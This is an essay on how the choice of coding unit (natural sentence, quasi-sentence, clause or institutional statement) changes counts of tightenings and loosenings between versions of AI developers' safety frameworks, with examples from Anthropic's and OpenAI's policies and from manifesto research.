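# Choosing the unit of analysis when coding revisions of AI safety policies

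## What a unit of analysis is and why counts of changes depend on it

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) states when a model would be too dangerous to train or release, and what the developer will do then. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A typical framework defines capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. In it, the developer promises to evaluate whether a model has crossed a threshold and states what follows if it has. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the first RSP tied each capability level to a set of safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause development if it could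 not put them in place in time.

The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but the European Union and California now set requirements for them, which *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) summarises. Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of any "material modification", to publish the new text with a justification.

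Developers revise these documents often. Zhu's corpus covers 43 texts from twelve developers, and in nine cases a developer replaced a file with a changed text without giving it a new version label. Seven of the twelve have issued at least two labelled versions, which yields nineteen version pairs (two consecutive published versions of one framework) to compare. Anthropic has revised most, and its revisions have become more frequent. Thirteen months passed between its first and second versions, while versions 3.0 to 3.4 all took effect within five months in 2026.

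The current RSP is version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls the policy a "living document" and requires the company to record changes from the previous version in a changelog. No newer version seems to have appeared by 12 November, when Zinner (2026) found, in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, that the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was a risk report from August. Another revision may be coming, since UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic was considering an update meant to preserve human control over the development of its models.

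OpenAI's case is less settled. The company first published the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and the second version, of April 2025, is in force. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) links the rewrite to Astra, a then unreleased model that had come close to the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still classified the model under the existing framework. There was no sign of the rewritten text by 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a general account of its safeguards.

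### Tightening, loosening and material change

Someone who compares two versions of a framework usually wants to know whether the later one requires more or less of the developer. Many edits don't affect this. A material change alters what the developer has to do, rather than only rewording the text. Zhu counts a change as material if it affects the scope of a commitment, its threshold or trigger, the actor, the strength of the obligation, how much the developer discloses, or the consequence. A tightening is a material change that makes the terms more demanding, and a loosening is one that makes them less demanding. Some studies call these strengthening and weakening.

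"Demanding" here refers to the burden on the developer, which does not always match the effect on safety. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that its latest evaluations had come three days late, that the delay had improved their quality, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. Even if the longer interval did improve the work, the change is a loosening because it requires testing twice a year instead of four times. A coder (the person who assigns the codes) can record that direction from the text alone, but would need evidence from outside the document to judge the effect on safety.

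It is harder to tell a material change from a rewording. Version 3.0 of the RSP had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which could be read as AI doubling either the rate of progress in capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first reading in version 3.1 and presented this as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. But doubled productivity need not double progress, as Anthropic notes in version 3.4, so the threshold would presumably have been reached earlier under the productivity reading. A coder who had read the old text that way will see a loosening, while one who had read it the other way will see a rewording. Agreeing on the unit of analysis would not resolve such disagreements, because they are about what the text means.

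### Unitizing, the unit of analysis and the context unit

The terms for the other kind of disagreement come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, whose standard textbook is Klaus Krippendorff's *Content Analysis*. Unitizing means dividing a text into units, before or while coding it. The unit of analysis is the piece of text or content that receives one code and counts as one in the totals. Krippendorff, in Zhu's paraphrase, holds that no decision shapes a content analysis more than the choice of unit, and that none is harder to detect in the published results. It is hard to detect because a reader who sees a total of "twelve loosenings" can't tell from it what the coder counted as one loosening.

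The context unit is the surrounding text that a coder may read to code a unit. It is normally larger than the unit of analysis and does not affect how many units are counted, but it can change the codes. RSP 3.4 requires the company's risk reports to document evaluations "for each in-scope model", and an earlier subsection explains which models are in scope. Suppose that a later version narrowed that explanation but left the sentence about evaluations unchanged. A coder who may read only that sentence would record no change. A coder with the whole document as context unit would record that the duty to document evaluations now covers fewer models.

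Coders can find units by form or by meaning. Punctuation marks off a sentence, and grammar marks off a clause, a part of a sentence with its own verb. A promise or a duty has no such marker, so the coder has to understand the passage to know where the unit begins and ends. The textbook chapter *Segmenting the Data* stresses this difference. When a formal rule fixes the boundaries, coders divide a text differently only through fatigue or inattention, and they can correct the mistake. When the boundaries depend on judgement, coders may disagree in good faith, so the study needs to check whether they find the same units as well as whether they give them the same codes. The chapter cites a review by Neuendorf, who found content analysts dividing their material by joke, by violent act and even by instance of cigarette smoking, and reported that few of them checked agreement on the units.

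That favours units of form for reliability, but they may not fit the phenomenon being coded. The chapter's advice is to choose the unit in which the phenomenon "lives", and it illustrates the alternatives with a line of pets walking past. If the segments are too short, a coder sees only part of an animal, cannot tell whether it is a cat or a dog, and may count one cat twice. If they are too long, one segment can contain both a cat and a dog, so no single code is right.

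Sentences are unreliable units for coding safety frameworks because one sentence can contain several rules and one duty can span several sentences. Under one sentence in RSP 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic could loosen the approval rule and tighten the rule on who may propose changes, and a sentence count would record only one changed sentence. In another passage, Anthropic promises a yearly third-party review of whether it has followed the policy, and a second sentence limits that review to procedure and excludes substantive outcomes. The second sentence makes no promise of its own, so a sentence count gives two units where a reader would probably see one duty.

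The Manifesto Project, which codes the programmes of political parties, takes a middle way by splitting sentences wherever they state more than one proposition. Another tactic, which the chapter recommends where possible, is to replace a judgement with a formal sign of the same thing. Morris, a researcher on comedy, first defined a joke as a set of comments organised around one target, which took a good deal of interpretation, and later as a comment that made the audience laugh. The nearest equivalent for a framework would be to count every statement that contains "we will". That rule works badly on RSP 3.4 because it includes "we will strive to", which promises effort but no result, and misses "A Risk Report will cover", which introduces a firm requirement about which models a report must include.

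### Net count and loosening share

Two figures commonly summarize the coder's list of tightenings and loosenings. *T* denotes the number of tightenings and *L* the number of loosenings.

- Net count = *T* − *L*
- Loosening share = *L* / (*L* + *T*)

A version pair with four tightenings and six loosenings has a net count of −2 and a loosening share of 60%. The two figures always agree on the overall direction, because the net count is negative and the share is above 50% exactly when loosenings outnumber tightenings. The net count tends to be further from zero for longer documents and finer units, so −2 means something different in a short policy than in a long one. The share removes that effect but doesn't show how many changes were made, since 60% could describe ten changes or two hundred. The share is undefined when a revision contains no tightenings or loosenings.

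Both figures also give every unit equal weight, so halving the number of evaluations counts as much as dropping one name from a list of people who receive the results. A researcher could weight the units differently, but this would require further judgement because no choice of unit determines the weights.

### An invented example

The following sentence is made up for illustration and comes from no developer's framework. The first version reads:

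> We will run evaluations every three months and share results with an external reviewer.

The second version reads:

> We will run evaluations every six months, share results with two external reviewers and publish a summary.

A coder who works by sentence has one unit before and one after. That unit is a mixed change, because it loosens the policy by halving the frequency of testing and tightens it by having a second reviewer see the results and giving the public a summary. A coder who works by clause has two units before and three after. The clause on running evaluations is a loosening, the clause on sharing results is a tightening, and the clause on publishing a summary is an addition, since it has no counterpart in the earlier version.

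Neither result fits the two formulas directly, so the sentence coder needs a rule for mixed changes and the clause coder needs one for additions. Each could leave that case out of the formulas and report it separately. Alternatively, the sentence coder could follow Zhu, who codes a mixed change as a weakening and flags it, and the clause coder could treat a new duty as a tightening. The same edit therefore has four defensible summaries, two for each unit.

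| Unit and rule | Tightenings | Loosenings | Net count | Loosening share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, mixed change set aside | 0 | 0 | 0 | no value |
| Sentence, mixed change coded as loosening | 0 | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Clause, addition set aside | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Clause, addition coded as tightening | 2 | 1 | +1 | 33% |

The second row describes a revision that only loosens, and the fourth describes one that mostly tightens. Yet all four coders understood the sentence in the same way and would agree that testing has become rarer and outside scrutiny has increased. The choice of rule produces some of the spread and the choice of unit produces the rest, but the two are linked. The mixed change exists only because the coder chose the sentence as the unit, and the addition appears as a separate item only because the coder chose the clause. *Segmenting the Data* describes a problem like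 the one in the second row. A rule that codes every segment containing a cat as "cat" finds all the cats but undercounts the dogs. A study that codes mixed changes as loosenings will likewise undercount tightenings, and the larger its units, the more mixed changes it will have.

When a revision changes a single sentence, readers can check the wording themselves and ignore the totals. Few people will do that for a whole framework, so the totals become the finding. For example, Zhu's study of 710 commitment instances reports that 75% of the changes it traced weaken or remove a commitment. Journalists and regulators can easily repeat that figure without the definition of a commitment it depends on. A developer could choose a unit that makes its revision look better, and a critic could choose one that makes it look worse, but more often, probably, each will pick whatever unit seems natural and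 never mention it.

Developers' own accounts of their revisions count changes in units of different sizes. Anthropic's history page lists three numbered changes for version 3.3, the third of which is a batch of "minor terminology changes". Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* instead groups all changes to the policy since the previous risk report under five headings. For version 3.1, the history page lists two minor updates and some smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu compared versions 3.0 and 3.1 commitment by commitment and found five material changes. The gap between two and five may come partly from the unit and partly from a different view of what is material, and readers cannot tell from the totals alone how much each contributes.

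## Sentences and the Manifesto Project's quasi-sentences

A natural sentence is a stretch of text that ends at a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or semicolon. No unit is easier to find, since a program can split a text at these marks, and two people who follow the rule will get the same list. To compare two versions of a policy by sentence, a coder splits both texts and matches each old sentence with its counterpart in the new one. The coder then reads every matched pair whose wording differs and records whether the change is a tightening, a loosening, a mixed change or a mere rewording. Unmatched old sentences count as removals, and unmatched new ones as additions.

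Even this rule needs supplements. Benoit, Daubler and colleagues (2011) wrote a set for party manifestos in *Coding Instructions and Dataset Description from Manifesto Text Unitization Study*. A colon does not end a sentence. Each bullet point counts as a sentence whatever its punctuation, but the few words that introduce the bullets don't count separately. Coders normally leave out headings. Where only line breaks separate the items in a list, the coder may treat them as sentences if they are obviously separate statements, which still requires a little judgement.

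### What punctuation misses in a safety framework

These rules are hard to apply to safety frameworks, because much of the content is outside ordinary paragraphs. Developers usually publish frameworks as PDFs, and extracting the text can introduce errors. With OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), extraction software can drop the last character of a list item. The risk category "Persuasion" becomes "Persuasio", and several items lose their full stops, presumably for the same reason. A program that splits text at full stops then joins those items to whatever follows. It also wrongly ends sentences at "e.g." and in references such as "Appendix C.3".

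Tables cause a different problem. In the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), some of the most important duties are in table cells. One is to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capabilities until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. This duty is written as a fragment with no subject or full stop, and it appears three times, for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A coder who counts bullets would count three units, so if a later version dropped the halt, that single decision would enter the totals as three loosenings. This is defensible if the three risks deserve separate counts, but it inflates the total if the halt is one rule.

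Footnotes can contain duties as well as definitions, so a coder who skips them to get a cleaner text will lose both. One footnote in version 2 contains OpenAI's promise to build safeguards against both biological and chemical threats. Under another, models derived from a model below the High threshold, for instance by fine-tuning, will ordinarily not need additional safety measures. Zhu codes this second footnote as a loosening and uses it as a training example for coders. OpenAI's changelog omits it, so someone who read only the main text and the changelog would miss it.

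Better software and a rule for footnotes would solve most of these problems, but they wouldn't help with a sentence that contains several promises. In one sentence of the Beta framework, OpenAI allows itself to deploy only models whose risk score after safeguards is "medium" or below, and to develop further only models that score "high" or below. A coder working by sentence would have only one code for both limits, as with Anthropic's rules on changing its policy. Version 2 covers deployment and development in separate sentences, so the sentence count rises even though the subject matter is the same.

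### Why the Manifesto Project cuts sentences

Political scientists encountered the problem of sentences that make more than one claim decades ago. The Manifesto Project, which began in 1979 as a group of researchers comparing party policy, codes parties' election programmes to measure what positions they take and how much they emphasise them. According to *Back to the basics* (Cova, 2023), the project's data now cover more than a thousand parties in over fifty countries from 1945 onward, and almost six hundred peer-reviewed publications have used them.

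The project hires coders in each country and trains them with a handbook. In the edition by Volkens (2002), *Manifesto Coding Instructions*, the coder puts each unit into exactly one of 56 categories, such as "Military: positive", "Welfare State Expansion" or "Environmental Protection". If no category fits, the unit is left uncoded but still counts towards the total. The basic result for a manifesto is the percentage of its units in each category. A party that devotes 12% of its units to welfare expansion and 2% to the military presumably cares more about welfare, or at least wants voters to believe it does.

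Such percentages depend on the unit because their denominator is the total number of units. If the units were natural sentences, a party's writing style would affect its measured priorities. Volkens illustrates this with two short sentences, "We will cut taxes" and "We will reduce our military forces". A party that writes them separately gets one unit on taxes and one on the military. If it joins them with "and", it makes the same promises but gets a single unit, which can have only one category, so the data omit one of the promises. The distortion would be worse in comparisons between countries because, as Cova notes, typical sentence length varies by country, language and party family.

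The Manifesto Project's unit of analysis is the quasi-sentence, which is all or part of a natural sentence that states one distinct policy proposition. Volkens calls this proposition an "argument", meaning the expression of one political idea or issue. The 2021 edition of the handbook, which Cova quotes, uses the phrase one statement or "message" instead.

### When to cut and when not to

The coder starts from the natural sentence and asks how many arguments it contains. Under the handbook's test, the coder repeats the nouns or verbs that the parts share and checks whether each part can then stand as a separate sentence. "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces" passes because repeating "we will" produces two complete promises.

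A reason can also be a separate unit. Volkens splits "Because we want freedom, we need strong military forces" in two because freedom and military strength are both political goals. List items count as if full stops separated them, even when they belong to the same policy field. A party that promises to ban chemical weapons, refuse cruise missiles and open talks on removing nuclear bases has made three arguments, although all three concern disarmament and will receive the same code.

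A sentence that expresses one idea is one quasi-sentence, however long it is. But a quasi-sentence always ends at a full stop, even if the idea continues in the next sentence. In another of the handbook's examples, a party says in three sentences that it will defend the interests of farmers, that it envisages several measures to this end, and that it will increase payments to farmers. The second sentence has no policy content of its own, but the coder still counts it as a separate quasi-sentence and codes it as "Agriculture", like the other two.

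A quasi-sentence can be shorter than a natural sentence but never longer. Coders can therefore split a safety framework's sentence when it contains several rules, but they can't combine several sentences that set out a single duty. For example, Anthropic promises a yearly third-party review in one sentence and limits that promise in another, so the promise would still be two units.

Coders work through one paragraph at a time. They mark its quasi-sentences, reread the whole paragraph for context and write a category number in the margin beside each unit. They don't count section headings, tables of contents, statistics or introductory remarks by party leaders. Because the same person identifies the units and codes them at almost the same time, the two judgements can influence each other. A coder who sees two categories in a sentence has a reason to split it, but may leave it whole if they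 see only one.

The handbook applies the rules to a short passage in which a party announces new foreign policy initiatives and then lists six: promoting peace, three disarmament measures, more development aid, and protection for refugees. Volkens prints the passage once with bullet points and once as running prose, and finds seven quasi-sentences in each. The unit is meant to give the same count regardless of layout. Under Benoit and colleagues' rules for natural sentences, however, the bulleted version has seven, because each bullet counts as one, and the prose version has two.

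### From quasi-sentences to a left-right score

The project's best-known product is a score that places a manifesto on a scale from left to right. Däubler and Benoit, in *Scaling hand-coded political texts to learn more about left-right policy content*, count left-right positions among the most widely used measures in comparative politics. The standard scale treats thirteen of the categories as right-wing and thirteen as left-wing. With *R* for the number of right-wing units, *L* for the number of left-wing units and *N* for the number of all units, the formula is

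- Left-right score = 100 × (*R* − *L*) / *N*

The score runs from −100, where every unit is left-wing, to +100, where every unit is right-wing. Units in the remaining categories, such as environmental protection, count only towards *N*. They pull the score towards zero, so adding a long passage on the environment to a manifesto makes the party look more centrist, even if the rest of the text stays the same. *Scaling policy preferences from coded units of political texts* (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues, 2011) proposes a logarithmic scale that avoids known flaws of this formula.

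The standard scale counts peace, disarmament and internationalism as left-wing, which covers six of the seven quasi-sentences in the foreign-policy passage. The seventh, the promise to refugees, falls under "Freedom and Human Rights", which counts as right-wing, so the score is 100 × (1 − 6) / 7, or −71. A coder who uses natural sentences on the prose version has to give the long sentence a single code. Disarmament is the obvious choice because three of the sentence's six items concern it, but the promise to refugees is then left out of the coding.

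| Layout of the passage | Quasi-sentences | Score | Natural sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 7 | −71 | 7 | −71 |
| Running prose | 7 | −71 | 2 | −100 |

A gap of 29 points is large, but the passage is very short. We would need to test complete manifestos to know whether similar gaps appear in them.

### The case for returning to natural sentences

Däubler, Benoit and colleagues (2012), in *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts*, examine whether natural sentences can replace quasi-sentences. They accept the reason for the quasi-sentence, which is to capture all the political information whatever the author's style. But they argue that human coders are highly unreliable at identifying quasi-sentences because the boundaries are "endogenous", meaning that a coder can find them only by interpreting the text. Punctuation is "exogenous", since it exists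 before anyone interprets the text, and a program can find it without error. If the two units produce no appreciable difference in measured political content, researchers have a strong case for using natural sentences.

Däubler and colleagues give an example from the 2001 manifesto of Australia's National Party, in which the party wrote that nobody disputes the need for "production sustainability and its matching twin, environmental sustainability". The project's coder treated this as one quasi-sentence about the environment. Däubler and colleagues point out that another coder could plausibly have split it at the "and" and coded the first half as "Productivity". That would add one unit to the total and slightly lower the percentage for every category assigned to neither half.

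For the comparison, Benoit and colleagues used manifestos that trained coders from the project had already marked up by hand. Under their published recording rules, a researcher entered each quasi-sentence as a row in a spreadsheet, with its category, its length in words, and the serial numbers of the natural sentence and paragraph that contained it. The team kept the original coders' divisions. Some quasi-sentences ran across several natural sentences, which the handbook forbids, and the team treated each of these stretches as one natural sentence. Where a coder had written two categories beside one unit, the researcher recorded only the first.

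The resulting data contained 8,481 quasi-sentences in 57 categories, including "uncoded". The team could not read the handwritten codes for 24 of the quasi-sentences (0.28%). Because each row linked a quasi-sentence to its natural sentence, Däubler and colleagues could measure the political content of the same text with either unit. To check the data, they recalculated the category percentages from the quasi-sentences, and the results matched the project's published figures very closely, though not perfectly. They concluded that natural sentences are valid units for this kind of coding.

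They also drew on a coding experiment by Braun, Mikhaylov and Schmitt, which used an excerpt from the British Liberal Democrats' manifesto for the 1999 European election. The excerpt has 83 natural sentences. The Euromanifestos Project, which had used the same text to train coders, counted 112 quasi-sentences in it, or 1.35 per sentence.

Those two numbers help explain why the choice of unit matters so little. If every sentence contains at least one quasi-sentence, the 29 additional units come from at most 29 sentences. At least 54 of the 83 sentences (65%) are therefore single quasi-sentences, for which the two units are identical. Many of the others probably resemble the disarmament list, whose parts all receive the same code, so merging them changes the sentence's weight but not its topic.

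A short formula shows when that weight matters. Suppose that a natural sentence contains *m* quasi-sentences and that a fraction *p* of them belongs to some category, say welfare. A count by quasi-sentence gives the sentence a weight of *m*, while a count by sentence gives it a weight of one. If sentences can be split fractionally between categories, the difference over the whole manifesto is

- Share by quasi-sentence − share by natural sentence = Cov(*m*, *p*) / mean of *m*

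Cov(*m*, *p*) is the covariance between the number of quasi-sentences in a sentence and the share of them that concerns welfare. It is zero when the two have no linear relation. The two counts differ noticeably only if a party tends to put its welfare promises into sentences with unusually many or unusually few quasi-sentences. A coder also has to give each sentence a single code, which adds a rounding error. Some of these errors raise the welfare count and others lower it, and over hundreds of sentences they should largely cancel.

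*Strategies for political-statement segmentation* (2025) reports that the Manifesto Project's annotation practices, which use quasi-sentences, are still prevalent. This creates a problem for automatic coding. Language models can now classify statements well across languages, but someone has to mark where each statement starts and ends, because existing language-processing tools don't. Natural sentences would avoid this problem, and *A natural sentences approach to the computer coding of party manifestos* (2003) had already proposed them for coding large numbers of manifestos quickly.

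### Whether the result holds for revisions

This finding may not apply to safety frameworks, though if it did, a researcher could let a program find all the units. It rests on an assumption, which Däubler and colleagues state in a footnote, that differences between individual units are not of interest and that the purpose of the coding is to produce aggregate measures. But someone who studies a revision often wants to know which promise the developer weakened. Even when only the totals matter, they come from far fewer units in a safety framework than in a manifesto.

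The denominator of the left-right score is every unit in the manifesto. The denominator of the loosening share is only the units that became tighter or looser, and most of a framework may not have changed. xAI's revision between August and December 2025 is an extreme case. Zhu traced 43 commitments from the earlier version and found that 39 had not changed materially. Of the other four, one had become looser and three tighter, a loosening share of 25%. Reversing the direction of one of those four changes would move the share by 25 points, whereas moving one sentence to another category in a manifesto of 1,000 sentences changes a category's percentage by 0.1 points.

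Suppose xAI's one loosening had been in the same sentence as one of the three tightenings. A coder using quasi-sentences would still report that 25% of the changes were loosenings. A coder using natural sentences would have two tightenings and one mixed change, so the share would be 33% if the mixed change counted as a loosening and 0% if it were set aside. In OpenAI's revision from Beta to version 2, where Zhu counts 30 loosenings and 2 tightenings, the same merger would move the share from 94% to 97% however the coder treated the mixed change. The choice of unit is therefore most likely to change the conclusion when a revision is small or evenly balanced, and can hardly change it when the revision is lopsided.

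Pooling many revisions would help only partly. Errors cancel in a manifesto because they go in different directions, but a fixed rule for mixed changes, such as Zhu's, pushes them all in the same direction. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments in that study, 54 are flagged as mixed, and excluding them lowers the overall loosening share from 75% to 70%. Adding revisions would not shrink that gap, because they would bring more mixed changes, coded by the same rule. Using natural sentences would probably widen it, since a sentence often contains more than one commitment, and those commitments can change in opposite directions.

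There is also less reason to expect the parts of a policy sentence to receive the same code. Manifesto sentences tend to stay on one topic, so merging two quasi-sentences often merges two identical codes. The invented sentence about three-monthly evaluations also stayed on one topic, so a coder of topics would see no conflict in it, but its revision tightened one part and loosened another. A drafter might even do this deliberately, tightening one part to make up for loosening the other.

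The manifesto categories also miss much of what a revision changes. Cova reports that, under the handbook's rules, goals usually take precedence over means. In a safety framework, the goal of preventing catastrophe stays much the same from one version to the next, while the developer changes the means: who tests a model, how often, and what result stops a release. A measure that is robust for goals could therefore still not be robust for means.

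Natural sentences can still be useful units for coding frameworks. The finding of Däubler and colleagues probably holds for a study of how much of a framework's text deals with security and how much with governance, provided the coder has a sound rule for tables and footnotes. It gives much weaker support for using natural sentences to count tightenings and loosenings between a single pair of versions.

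### OpenAI's promise of external access

A sentence from OpenAI's Beta framework shows how the two units work on a real change. Under "External access", as Zhu transcribes it, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" to deepen the testing of frontier capabilities, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Zhu found that version 2 keeps only a clause that lets OpenAI decide whether to use third-party evaluators, and that OpenAI left the change out of its twelve-item changelog.

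A coder who works by natural sentence counts this as one unit, including the label, because a colon does not end a sentence. OpenAI had said that it would do something and now reserves the decision to itself, so the coder records one loosening. Zhu, who counts by commitment, also has a single entry. It was originally a removal and became a weakening after three repeat runs of the coding all matched the third-party clause to the old promise, but both count as loosenings in the totals.

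External research and government access seem better coded as two quasi-sentences than as one. The sentence can be split under the handbook's test, because "We will continue to enable external research" and "We will continue to enable government access" are both complete promises, and Volkens separates distinct issues even when they belong to the same field. OpenAI could also have kept one promise and broken the other, for example by admitting government testers while turning academics away. The argument for a single quasi-sentence is that the two share a verb and a purpose, and "external" may apply to both, in which case OpenAI was simply promising to let outsiders examine its models.

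Based on the handbook's example about freedom and military forces, the coder might count the purpose, deeper testing, as a third unit. That would add a unit without adding a loosening, since the purpose places no separate duty on OpenAI that a revision could relax.

With two quasi-sentences, the coder has to look for two counterparts in version 2. The clause on third-party evaluation is a plausible match for external research, which gives one loosening. The match for government access is less clear. The promise to government agencies is weaker if "third party" includes them and gone if it doesn't. Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI says it uses feedback from the US government and its partners "where appropriate" when it assesses risks, but this can't replace the old promise because OpenAI can take their feedback without giving them access to a model. Government access is therefore a loosening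 on either reading, so the coder records two loosenings when coding by quasi-sentence and one when coding by natural sentence.

Splitting only this commitment would raise the number of loosenings in OpenAI's revision from 30 to 31 and move the net count from −28 to −29, while the loosening share would stay at 94%. The difference would be more noticeable in a study of how developers treat outside testers, because Zhu's third-party involvement category contains only 20 material changes across all twelve version pairs. A researcher who split this commitment would have to apply the same test to the others in that category, and some of them might divide into a loosening and a tightening.

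## Clauses and the grammar of rules

Coders had to interpret OpenAI's promise to decide whether it covered one kind of external access or two. Some researchers tie the unit to grammar to leave less to the coder's interpretation. The simplest such unit is the clause, but a coder who counts verbs would miss the second kind of access, because a single verb, "enable", governs both. Two established methods, one from election research and the other from the study of laws and regulations, also look at the words that go with the verb.

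### Verb phrases in Austrian manifestos

The Austrian National Election Study (AUTNES) codes party manifestos, as the Manifesto Project does, but divides them by grammatical rules. Dolezal, Ennser-Jedenastik and colleagues, in *Analyzing Manifestos in their Electoral Context*, base these rules on Noam Chomsky's early work on syntax. Chomsky's kernel sentence is the shortest complete grammatical sentence, such as "we will cut taxes". It has one noun phrase (a noun or pronoun with any attached adjectives or relative clauses) and one verb phrase (a verb with a second noun phrase). AUTNES coders generally make one unit, called a statement, for each verb phrase.

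Because the verb phrase includes the object, a verb with several objects produces several statements. In 2006 the Austrian People's Party (ÖVP) promised in one sentence to secure six things for the future: a successful economy, reliable welfare, opportunities in learning, opportunities in education, healthy food and a healthy environment. The coder repeats the subject and verb before each object to get six kernel sentences, then shortens each to a standard form such as "ÖVP for a reliable welfare regime". The noun in "for the future" doesn't produce a seventh statement because it only specifies the party's plans.

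Coders need some judgement to decide what merely specifies a plan and who is speaking. In 2008 the Greens wrote that the Austrian environment was in a poor state thanks to the Social Democrats and the People's Party. A coder who followed grammar alone would record two sentences in which those parties seem to take a position against the environment. Instead, the coder adds the Greens as the speaker and records two criticisms, one of each party.

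Splitting can also change what a sentence means. The Freedom Party wrote in 2008 that more than 400,000 people in Austria care for relatives or close acquaintances at home. Dolezal and colleagues split this into two statements, that 400,000 people care for relatives and that 400,000 care for close acquaintances. The party claimed neither, since its figure covered both groups together. This does little harm in a manifesto study that codes both statements as reports of fact rather than party positions, but in a safety framework it could produce a false result. Suppose a developer promises to test each model "in-house or with a partner", which is one duty that can be fulfilled in two ways. A coder who splits the sentence at "or" will count two duties, and will record a loss if the next version removes the partner option, although the developer still has to test every model.

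### The parts of a rule

The Institutional Grammar, which the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom introduced in 1995, is a scheme for breaking rules into standard parts. Researchers have since revised it several times, and *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) gives coders step-by-step instructions for one such revision. Most of its examples come from the regulation of organic farming. The unit is the institutional statement. A statement that regulates behaviour can have six components, all of which appear in this sentence adapted from the codebook: "Once certified, organic farmers must not apply synthetic chemicals to crops, or else the certifier will revoke their certification."

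| Component | What the coder records | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | who has to act or refrain | organic farmers |
| Deontic | the modal word: must, may, must not | must not |
| Aim | the action | apply |
| Object | what the action affects | synthetic chemicals; crops |
| Context | when the rule applies and how to carry out the action | once certified |
| Or else | the sanction | the certifier will revoke their certification |

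A rule needs only an actor, an action and a context, and the context can be implicit, in which case the rule applies under all conditions. The context has two parts: an activation condition, which brings the rule into force ("once certified"), and an execution constraint, which limits how the actor carries out the action ("within 60 days"). This distinction is useful for comparing versions of a safety framework. When Anthropic moved from evaluations every three months to every six, it changed an execution constraint but not the actor or the action. Raising the capability level at which a safeguard becomes necessary would have changed an activation condition.

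A statement is atomic if each of its components has at most one value and it has no "or else". To make a compound rule atomic, the coder splits it and repeats the shared components in each new statement. For example, "Inspectors must sign and file reports" becomes "Inspectors must sign reports" and "Inspectors must file reports". The coder joins these with AND to preserve the original logic, and joins alternatives with OR. At the codebook's basic level of detail, the coder must separate actions this way but may leave multiple actors, objects or conditions together.

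The coder must not split a rule if this would change its meaning. Frantz and Siddiki give the example of a farmer who must pay $250 in total for application and service fees. Splitting the rule into two statements of $250 each would double the bill, so the fees stay together. By the same test, the Freedom Party's sentence would have stayed whole.

Rules can also depend on other rules. A sanction is a complete statement with its own actor and action, and it can have a sanction of its own. In one of the codebook's chains, farmers must comply with the regulations, or else the certifier must suspend or revoke their certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifier's accreditation. Without a further duty that the codebook includes, this chain contains four atomic statements, because suspending and revoking are separate actions. A statement can also sit inside a component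 of another statement. In "Inspectors must ensure that organic farmers comply with organic farming regulations", the farmers' compliance is the object of the inspectors' duty. Researchers who count statements have to decide beforehand whether to count embedded ones separately.

Finally, some statements define things without directly regulating anyone's behaviour, and it can be unclear whether a statement is a definition or a rule. The codebook discusses a sentence that begins "The functions of the Board shall be" and then lists them, which a coder can read as defining the board or as giving it duties. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, has the same ambiguity in a sentence that lists the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties in seven numbered items. A coder would count that sentence as one statement if it defines a post and as at least seven if it assigns duties.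 Frantz and Siddiki recommend choosing a reading before coding begins, or coding such statements both ways.

### The "Audits" provision, step by step

A short provision of version 2.2 shows how far these methods can diverge. Models that reach certain capability thresholds must meet Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. To show compliance, the company must satisfy four criteria, the third of which is "Audits".

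The provision has two parts. In the first, Anthropic is to develop plans to (1) audit and assess the design and implementation of its security programme and (2) share the findings, and updates on any repairs, with management "on an appropriate cadence". In the second, Anthropic writes that it expects this to include independent validation of threat modelling and risk assessment results, a sample-based audit of how well the security controls work, and periodic, broad and independent testing by expert red-teamers who are renowned in the industry and have won recognition in competitions.

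The sentence count depends on whether a semicolon ends a sentence. The provision has two full stops, but semicolons separate the three kinds of testing. Under Benoit and colleagues' rules, a semicolon ends a natural sentence, so the provision has four natural sentences, two of which are only noun phrases.

The number of clauses depends on which verbs the coder counts. The provision has eight verbs: "develop", "audit", "assess", "share", "expect", "include" and two that describe the red-teamers. A coder who ignores infinitives counts only four clauses, leaving out auditing, assessing and sharing but keeping two clauses about the red-teamers' reputation.

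To find the atomic statements, the coder first fills in the missing parts. "Develop" has no subject, but the main clause of the sentence introducing the four criteria begins with "we will need to", so the actor is Anthropic and the modal amounts to "must". The activation condition, that a model must meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, comes from the start of the section.

Read literally, the sentence has only one action, "develop", and everything that Anthropic plans to do is part of its object. If a revision removed the plan to share findings with management, the coder would see only a changed object. It seems better to treat "develop plans to" as a shared opening and split what follows into separate statements for auditing, assessing and sharing. Although Anthropic put auditing and assessing under a single number, splitting them is consistent with the codebook, which separates the similar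 pair "establish and maintain" in a farming rule.

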